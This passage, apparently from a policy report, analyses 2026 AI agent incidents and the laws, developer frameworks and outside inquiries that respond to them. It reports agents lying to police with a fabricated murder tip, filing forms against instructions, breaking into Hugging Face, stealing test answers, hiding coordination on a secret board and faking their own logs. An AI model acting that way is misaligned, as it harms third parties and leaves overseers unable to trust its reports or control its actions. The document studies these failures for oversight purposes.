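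According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model filled in the form and indicated that it might have information about one of the murders listed there. *Anthropic's Claude AI fabricates eyewitness account, submits false murder tip* (Sinkewicz, 2026) describes the submission as an invented eyewitness account. The tip was marked as spam in the website's records, and nobody forwarded it to the police.

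The police knew nothing about the incident until Anthropic notified them on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). That was 81 days after the model sent the tip. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites* (October 2026), the police called the delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable". They said in their statement that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families and investigators working to secure answers".

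Anthropic described the tip in its October 9 report, along with other unintended actions. In one case, an agent submitted a federal government form despite being told not to. In another, an agent used a flaw in a state website to get data without paying, according to *AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules* (Cross, 2026). Anthropic classed most of the behaviour in the report as "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given.

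That label fits the federal form better than it fits the murder tip. In Philadelphia, no restriction seems to have blocked the model. Anthropic had told it to carry out tasks on live websites chosen at random, and a test like that was likely to reach a form with real consequences eventually. But the model chose the task itself, and nobody had authorised it to lie to the police. It could have summarised one of the cases instead. Anthropic later cut off internet access for its internal evaluations, which prevents a repeat in those tests but doesn't show whether the model would invent a witness statement if a user asked it to fill in a form.

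### Three cases under the definitions

The table applies California's definition to the tip, to Mythos 5's upload of a malicious software package, and to the attack on Hugging Face. The New York and Illinois laws use the same definition, but neither was in force when these events happened.

| | Philadelphia tip | Mythos 5 package | Hugging Face break-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it a frontier model? | Unclear; depends on the computing used in training | Very likely | Very likely |
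| Death, injury or $1 billion in damage? | No | None known | None known |
| Did the model deceive its developer? | No; it lied to the police | Anthropic found no concealment | Arguably |
| Was this outside a test designed to elicit deception? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Did it show materially increased catastrophic risk? | Probably not | Disputable | Disputable |
| Reportable under the California definition? | Almost certainly not | Probably not | State officials said no; the text leaves room for doubt |

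The tip doesn't meet the deception clause because that clause requires the model to deceive its *developer*. However many false tips an agent sent to the police, it wouldn't meet this requirement unless it also misled Anthropic. If Haiku 4.5 used no more than $10^{26}$ operations in training, SB 53 wouldn't cover it. The law encourages but doesn't require developers to report incidents with smaller models.

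Whether the law requires reporting the package upload depends heavily on Anthropic's own investigation. Anthropic reported that Claude "never attempted to conceal evidence of its actions". Mythos 5 contradicted itself when researchers questioned copies of it about the incident, but that is weak evidence that it tried to defeat Anthropic's monitoring. The attack on a security firm's systems resembles the cyberattack described in the definition of catastrophic risk, but it caused far less than a billion dollars in damage.

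The Hugging Face attack is the hardest of the three cases. In July, Arnold and Llerena thought it might meet the deception requirement, because OpenAI's agents had bypassed restrictions and tried to pass a test with stolen answers. But the agents may simply have used every available means to solve the task, and no public evidence showed whether they had tried to hide what they did. Arnold and Llerena expected the "materially increased catastrophic risk" requirement to be the hardest to meet, because the attack had injured nobody and caused limited financial harm.

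On August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at OES, told a legislative hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. METR's report on the agents' secret messages and faked logs, published later that month, strengthened the deception argument.

Even so, the text leaves unclear whether this incident must be reported. The agents seem to have been trying to fool an automated grader, and a grader that scores a test may not count as "controls or monitoring". "Demonstrates" is also ambiguous. If an incident demonstrates increased risk by revealing that the danger was greater than people had thought, this one probably qualifies, since OpenAI itself calls it a warning shot. If the incident itself has to bring a catastrophe closer, the case for requiring a report is weaker.

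The attack isn't excluded from SB 53 just because it happened during a test. The law's exception applies only to an evaluation designed to elicit the deception, and OpenAI had designed its exercises to measure hacking ability. Mission Local summarises the law as covering incidents outside an evaluation, which makes the exception sound much broader than it is.

The EU rules might give a different answer for the two break-ins. A company that follows the Code should report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved, whether or not the model deceived anyone. It's unclear how far this duty covers a developer's own tests. The Act regulates models on the EU market, which may exclude the unreleased model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, but GPT-5.6 Sol's part in the attack makes it harder for OpenAI to argue that the duty didn't apply. The false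 tip almost certainly wasn't a serious incident under these rules, since it did no serious harm.

Public incident trackers use looser definitions than the law does. The OECD's AI-generated entry *OpenAI Slows AI Development After AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face* classifies the same attack as an "AI Incident", so incident counts from such trackers can't be compared with counts of legal reports.

### How governments heard about the incidents

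Much of what governments learned about the 2026 incidents came from voluntary disclosures, journalists and the victims. KQED reported that Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible. OpenAI published its account on July 21, a day after linking the intrusion to its agents. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, later announced an investigation, and members of Congress asked OpenAI for records with little success.

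Anthropic published its July findings a week after it began reviewing its transcripts. If the incidents had been reportable, that would have met California's 15-day deadline but probably not New York's 72-hour deadline. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that the company notified everyone affected. Anthropic briefed the White House on the actions in its October report that involved US government agencies, and it notified each agency.

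The Australian government waited longer to be told of an incident. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a government portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and accessed restricted data on health spending. OpenAI didn't tell the government until September 10, according to Cross. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese publicly criticised OpenAI, which apologised.

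A shorter deadline might not have helped much in these cases. The earliest incidents in Anthropic's July account dated from April, and nobody at the company had noticed them. A deadline that starts at discovery doesn't make developers find incidents sooner, and even New York's "reasonable belief" standard requires that somebody has seen the facts.

Voluntary disclosure also lets the company limit what outsiders examine. The METR and Redwood Research investigators studied only the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, though OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. At OpenAI's request, they agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated. Those are among the things a regulator would most want to know, but the reports current laws require wouldn't cover them either, since a date and a short description would satisfy most of the requirements. Arnold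 and Llerena therefore want regulators to have investigative powers as well.

### Where to set the threshold

A regulator that hears only about deaths and billion-dollar losses can't estimate how often agents overstep. Suppose that 1 unsanctioned action in 10,000 causes an injury and therefore triggers a report. After a year with no reports, the rule of three puts an upper limit of 3 on the expected number of reportable events. The corresponding limit on unsanctioned actions is

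$$\frac{3}{1/10{,}000}=30{,}000$$

So the regulator couldn't tell a year with no unsanctioned actions from one with tens of thousands. The 1 in 10,000 figure is invented, and the regulator wouldn't know the real one either. California's first yearly summary could easily be empty for this reason, so an empty summary would be little evidence of how agents had behaved.

OES has a reasonable defence of its narrow reading. It told Mission Local that the law isn't meant to make "every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". If companies had to report every step that an evaluator considered problematic, they might have sent in tens of thousands of reports in 2026. New York's governor announced the first full-time hire at the state's AI oversight office only in September (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The attorney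 general has since created a separate enforcement unit (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*), but even that unit couldn't read so many reports.

Officials can manage a large volume of reports by screening them, as the US nuclear regulator does. The effect on developers is more worrying. Suppose the agents at each of two companies take 100 unsanctioned actions a year. One company monitors its agents well and finds 80, while the other finds 10. If the law requires a report for every action found, the careful company will look eight times as dangerous and may face eight times as many awkward questions, which gives it a reason to monitor less.

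Arnold and Llerena describe a similar problem with risk assessments. If a company has to report only what it finds in an assessment, and no rule sets a minimum standard for that assessment, it has an incentive to do a poor one or none. They suggest combining minimum requirements with reports that companies can aggregate and anonymise.

For individual incidents, they would require a report when the information is likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks. This would cover unexpected behaviour, failures of safety or security, and signs of advanced ability in areas such as hacking. Deception or loss of control would still be enough to require a report, but would no longer be necessary. This test fits the purpose of reporting more closely, but it is hard to apply consistently because a company can sincerely believe that an incident taught it nothing new. OpenAI's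 staff saw several warning signs before the July attack but didn't recognise their significance.

A simpler rule would require a report whenever an agent, without authority, affected a system or person outside the company. Staff can usually establish this from logs without deciding what the agent intended or how much closer it brought a catastrophe. All three cases in the table would have qualified, as would many of the 19 incidents that OpenAI had listed by mid-October. This suggests that each large developer would file dozens of reports a year instead of thousands, at least until monitoring improves. The rule would not cover the agents' message board at OpenAI, arguably the most useful warning of all, so a regulator would need another way to learn about serious events inside a company.

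Reports of single incidents can't give a base rate, however low the reporting threshold, because nobody knows how many runs they came from. SB 53 doesn't require developers to report that number, but it already requires large developers to send OES a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. A short table in the same filing could give the number of agent runs, the share that was monitored, and the number of unsanctioned actions at each level of severity. The regulator could use the share monitored to correct for careful companies detecting more of their unsanctioned actions than careless ones. Individual reports could then be used to learn about causes, and their number would matter less.

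A single state would still see only some of the incidents. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests that states share confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. That could be the only way to notice a pattern in events too rare for any one company to see twice. Arnold and Llerena point out that some state laws restrict sharing companies' internal risk assessments, which are probably the most useful material to share.

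Deciding whether to keep incident reports secret is harder. Companies will be more candid if competitors and lawyers can't read their reports, and details of a break-in could help the next attacker. But outside researchers noticed things about the Hugging Face attack that officials might well have missed. Publishing a redacted account after the company has fixed the fault would keep much of the benefit of both secrecy and publication.

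Several of those involved now want a broader law. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes that SB 1047, the stricter bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, has asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to draw up new safety plans that revive parts of the vetoed bill (LAist, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report, also argues that California must ensure it gets enough information about serious incidents.

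Newsom's office told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". The law provides for a yearly review, first due by January 1, 2027, of which models and developers count as "frontier" and which developers count as "large". The review doesn't cover the definition of a critical safety incident, so the legislature would have to consider changing it without being prompted by the review.

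## What developers' frameworks promise after an incident

The reporting laws cover few unsanctioned actions, so developers decide what happens after most of them. Anthropic and OpenAI, whose agents caused the best-documented incidents of 2026, have both published frameworks for managing the risks of their most capable models. METR lists similar policies from Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. A customer or regulator would want to know whether these frameworks oblige the company to do anything after an incident, such as reassess the model, pause work, tell its board or publish.

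### Rules about what a model can do

Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI doesn't deploy models that "reach a High capability threshold" until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. If a model still in development "reaches a Critical capability threshold", OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions.

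Under these rules, an unsanctioned action matters only if it reveals an ability. The Hugging Face attack was strong evidence of hacking ability, and Astra's possible hacking ability, rather than any agent's conduct, committed OpenAI to a pause. Deleting a user's mail or sending the police a false tip takes no special ability, so an agent would come no closer to a capability threshold however many times it did either.

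OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet legal requirements such as those of the EU AI Act, does include a procedure for triaging, investigating and reporting "critical safety incidents". But California's law uses the same term, and if OpenAI uses the legal definition, the procedure won't apply to most of what happened in 2026. Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) that the company was revising its Preparedness Framework in August, so it has had a chance to add a trigger based on conduct.

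Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) relies more on regular reporting. Version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, about three weeks before the company disclosed its first incidents, provides for Risk Reports, which assess the danger from Anthropic's models, and for outside reviews of those reports. According to Anthropic's (2026) summaries of earlier revisions, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's board, has been able to request such a review since April. The Trust also approves the reviewers.

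In May Anthropic refined how it updates its assessment of a single model between regular reports. An incident would most naturally have an effect there, but none of the summaries up to then mentions an incident as a trigger. The closest statement is a clarification from April that Anthropic remains free to pause development "in any circumstances in which we deem them appropriate". Any company is free to pause its own work, so outsiders can't learn from this when Anthropic would do so.

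A useful trigger would specify an observable event and a deadline. For example, a developer could promise to rerun the incident and publish an updated risk assessment within 60 days whenever an agent gains unauthorised access to an outsider's system. Anthropic did something close to this voluntarily in 2026, but a company with less money or more to hide might not.

### Promises made since the summer

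In September Anthropic said it was setting up a regular process for publishing what it learns about model behaviour, "with clear criteria for what we report and when we report it". The criteria matter because a company that decides case by case can publish the incidents that make it look candid and withhold the rest. With fixed criteria, silence would at least mean the company hadn't found a qualifying event.

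Anthropic has also changed its tests. Before release, it now gives its models a hacking exercise that contains a deliberate set-up mistake and has no solution within the permitted targets. It also asks outside testers to let a model try to break out of its test environment, under close supervision and without an internet connection, before the real exercise starts. If the model succeeds, it should stop and report it. These tests should catch a repeat of the known incidents, but Anthropic thinks other gaps probably remain. In its big security effort in the spring, it had overlooked evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all".

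OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, covers the research, internal use, and release stages. OpenAI cuts models off from the internet during training and now automatically stops the work if its monitoring detects that a model has connected anyway, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). In research, it can also cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

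Somebody has to order the shutdown first. OpenAI allows its staff up to 30 minutes to establish that a severe alert is false, so the decision could take about 50 times as long as the shutdown itself. Either delay would have been short enough for a shutdown to interrupt the Hugging Face attack, which lasted for days.

OpenAI says its stricter requirements, which include alignment tests before internal use, are slowing releases. The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that failing the tests has consequences. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* had proposed a more demanding rule, under which developers would need structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a *safety case*, a full argument from evidence about the risk, of the kind the aviation and nuclear industries use. OpenAI calls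 that "an aspirational north star", so it isn't yet a commitment.

Such a rule could give incidents real consequences, because a developer with an unexplained incident would struggle to complete the argument. If OpenAI had applied the rule to the hacking exercises it resumed on July 7, staff would presumably have had to explain why agents had taken over an internal server before the exercises could resume. In practice, they only had to close the weaknesses.

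The US government has also started asking for more. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), published in October by NIST, NSA and CISA, sets out ten voluntary practices. It defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's limits on the task or means of human oversight. The definition doesn't require anyone to be hurt, so it covers far more than California's. The practices include keeping evidence, checking containment before restarting the agents, telling affected parties, notifying the government and sharing information publicly.

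The White House has used firmer language. After Anthropic's October disclosures, its AI task force said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and it put a defence official in charge of designing a process for this (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). In one of the disclosed cases, a practice copy of a government form had failed to load, and Claude found the real one on a live State Department website. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications there, none of which the department processed.

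### Two outside inquiries

A company's account of its own incident is more credible if outsiders can check it. METR and Redwood Research did this at OpenAI in August, and METR has an agreement to do it at Anthropic on very different terms.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Six days on site | Eight weeks at first, with extensions by mutual agreement |
| Period covered | June 26 to July 13 | Transcripts from outside the incidents' dates as well |
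| Access to staff | Conversations with nine researchers | Employees may share confidential information |
| Report | Published August 26 | None on METR's list of updates on November 23 |

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) set out the terms of their agreement with OpenAI in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The agreement covered seven questions. Six were close to ones METR had already proposed for such investigations, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the hacking exercises themselves had contributed to the behaviour. The agreement did not cover whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have behaved worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour.

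So OpenAI added a question about the circumstances and left out others that were mostly about propensity. This may not have been a deliberate attempt to shift the blame, since the question about the exercises was a good one and six days was very little time. But the report is much less useful than its length suggests for judging whether OpenAI's agents will do this again.

The investigators also couldn't question the research model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use the model either. That ruled out the kind of reruns that helped overturn Anthropic's first explanation of its incidents. The investigators could establish what the agents did and what reasons they wrote down, but they couldn't test those reasons.

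OpenAI had planned for two days but invited the investigators back twice, and the extra time greatly improved the evidence. On the first two visits, the investigators worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of intrusion. Almost any agent in such a sample will look like an attacker, although many agents on the message board never joined the attack. For the last visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the board. The investigators traced 100 randomly chosen messages to the agents that wrote them and concluded that the transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the board's relevant activity.

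Many of these transcripts were millions of tokens long, far more than three people could read in six days, so Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the analysis, using about $400,000 of credits that OpenAI provided. The model had taken part in the attack, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, much as Anthropic's monitor had accepted Mythos 5's claim to be in a simulation. The investigators checked what they could by hand but couldn't rule out that the model had misled them. Having another company's model repeat part of the analysis would be a sensible precaution next time.

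Anthropic's terms look much better for finding a cause, because METR can look for a pattern outside the dates of the incidents and ask staff about training. Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks necessary, although an extension formally needs both sides' consent. If the eight weeks began in September, they were over by late November. METR's list doesn't include a report, but that is only weak evidence that METR hasn't published one, because the list also omits the August report on OpenAI.

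Wide access doesn't guarantee that the public will learn much. METR had extensive access for a separate report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions and say whether they depended on redacted material. OpenAI had a similar right to redact non-public information from the August report, and the investigators could say whether it had removed anything important.

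A company's right to veto publication undermines a review's independence more than a right to redact does. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked under such a veto and saw only the company's internal report. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR expects different terms in future. Suppose, though, that outsiders write ten reviews, five of them critical, and a company blocks four of the critical ones. The public sees six reviews, five of them favourable, and cannot tell that any are missing. If the company can only redact, and reviewers can disclose the redactions, readers at least know where the gaps are.

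Payment seems to be a smaller problem, since METR took no fee from OpenAI. But both inquiries depended on an invitation, and an investigator who expects to need another one has a reason to be tactful. Voluntary access has been growing, though. OpenAI had excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards from the August inquiry, but in October METR reported that one of its employees and one of Redwood's had spent three weeks stress-testing OpenAI's internal monitoring and had found several new weaknesses.

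### What an incident record has to hold

Most developers and researchers will never have inside access to another company, so they depend on what it writes down. Ezell and colleagues adapted methods from accident investigation, where analysts trace a chain of causes from an organisation's practices to one person's mistake. Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of AI agent incidents into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors. The table applies these categories to the incident with Yue's inbox.

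| | What it covers | Possible cause in Yue's case | Records that would help settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training data and methods, the system prompt, the software around the model | Compaction; the handling of stop messages | Exact versions of the model and software; a log of recent changes |
| Contextual factors | The task, the tools, the information available | A large inbox; permission to delete | Yue's prompts; the agent's permissions; the inbox before and after |
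| Cognitive errors | Failures to notice, understand, decide or carry out | The agent no longer had the instruction, or had it and went ahead | The summary after compaction; the chain of thought; when each stop message reached the model |

"Cognitive" here is a label for visible mistakes and doesn't imply that an agent thinks as a person does. The label is useful because different mistakes need different repairs. Yue's screenshot contains very little of what is in the last column, so the argument about her inbox has depended heavily on simulations.

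The same gap exists in professionally handled cases. In 2025 researchers found a flaw called EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. An outsider could make the assistant reveal private data by sending an email with hidden instructions. Microsoft fixed the flaw, but Ezell and colleagues point out that the public advisories don't establish whether the model mistook the instructions for the user's or recognised them as malicious and followed them anyway. Another company with a similar assistant would therefore know it had a problem but not which repair to try.

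Ezell and colleagues would have the incident report include the exact model version, the non-sensitive settings, the tools and a redacted log. Developers would not have to publish the complete logs and technical documentation, but would keep them for investigators who ask. In serious cases, developers would also give investigators secure access to the model so they could reconstruct the event. California's mandatory report has to include almost none of this.

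Logs are useful only if they still exist when an incident is discovered. According to Ezell and colleagues, in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and had agreements with some approved customers to store nothing. The January 2026 break-in by an early version of Opus 4.6 came to light in August. Anthropic still had that transcript, which came from one of its own tests, but by then there could have been no record of an incident at a customer's firm. Keeping everything forever would be bad for privacy, so their paper suggests longer storage where an agent handles money, accounts or other sensitive matters.

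The Hugging Face attack showed that an agent may falsify its own record, a problem the 2025 framework hardly addresses. Wijk and colleagues found tool calls that agents had faked in at least 96 of the transcripts they examined, about 7%. All the fakes they found were small, obvious tests, though subtler ones would be harder to find. A developer should therefore keep a copy of the log where the agent can't alter it. The record should also include the number of comparable runs, which the framework doesn't list.

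### Should inquiries be compulsory?

When an aircraft crashes in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigates. The board can demand evidence, and it decides, rather than the airline, what to ask and how far back to look. Manufacturers contribute experts, but the board writes the conclusions. It investigates to find causes, not to assign blame, and courts can't admit its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages.

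GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* explains why AI may need something similar. OpenAI notified EU authorities of the Hugging Face attack, but the EU's rules don't require an independent outside investigation, and California officials didn't think the attack had to be reported, so the only outside inquiry was voluntary. Hoefer adds that governments and companies will deal with AI harms more easily if they all work from the same factual record.

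One of companies' serious objections is secrecy. A rival might be able to use a training method as soon as it learns of one, whereas an airliner's design is hard to copy even for someone who has seen it. The NTSB's practice offers a partial answer, because its investigators read commercially sensitive material and listen to cockpit recordings without releasing the audio. An AI board could likewise examine a company's training data and publish only its conclusion about the cause. It would also need strict rules on employment, because an investigator could later go to work for a competitor.

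Security is a serious objection, because transcripts of a successful attack can include working methods and stolen credentials, and every extra organisation that holds them is another target. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. Investigators could reduce this risk by reading the material on the company's premises, as they did at OpenAI.

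Speed is another concern, because the NTSB often takes a year or more to finish a major investigation, and by then an AI developer may have replaced the model several times. But the NTSB usually publishes preliminary facts within about a month, and an AI board could do the same. The number of incidents would be harder to manage. If one team had spent eight weeks on each of the 19 incidents that OpenAI had listed by mid-October, it would have needed almost three years, so a board would have to screen incidents first, as the US nuclear regulator does.

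Wijk and colleagues found OpenAI's researchers forthcoming, but employees compelled to testify might bring lawyers and say less. Keeping the findings out of damages suits would help, but it wouldn't remove the fear of bad publicity or regulators. Developers might also respond by monitoring less, as they might under reporting rules, so a board would also need some power to check their monitoring.

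On balance, the case for compulsory inquiries is strong for a few kinds of incident, such as when an agent breaks into an outsider's systems or defeats its developer's controls. For other incidents, a good written record and voluntary access are probably enough. The most valuable powers would be to set the period and the questions, and to require the developer to preserve the model so that investigators can rerun it. Without this last power, even an inquiry with unlimited time could have failed to find out why the agents attacked Hugging Face.

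OpenAI has moved some way towards independent investigation. Its *Building standards for the next phase of AI* calls for common protocols for reporting incidents, and its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* backs stronger public institutions to support independent assessments. But supporting an assessment is much easier for a company than accepting an investigator who can overrule it on what to examine.
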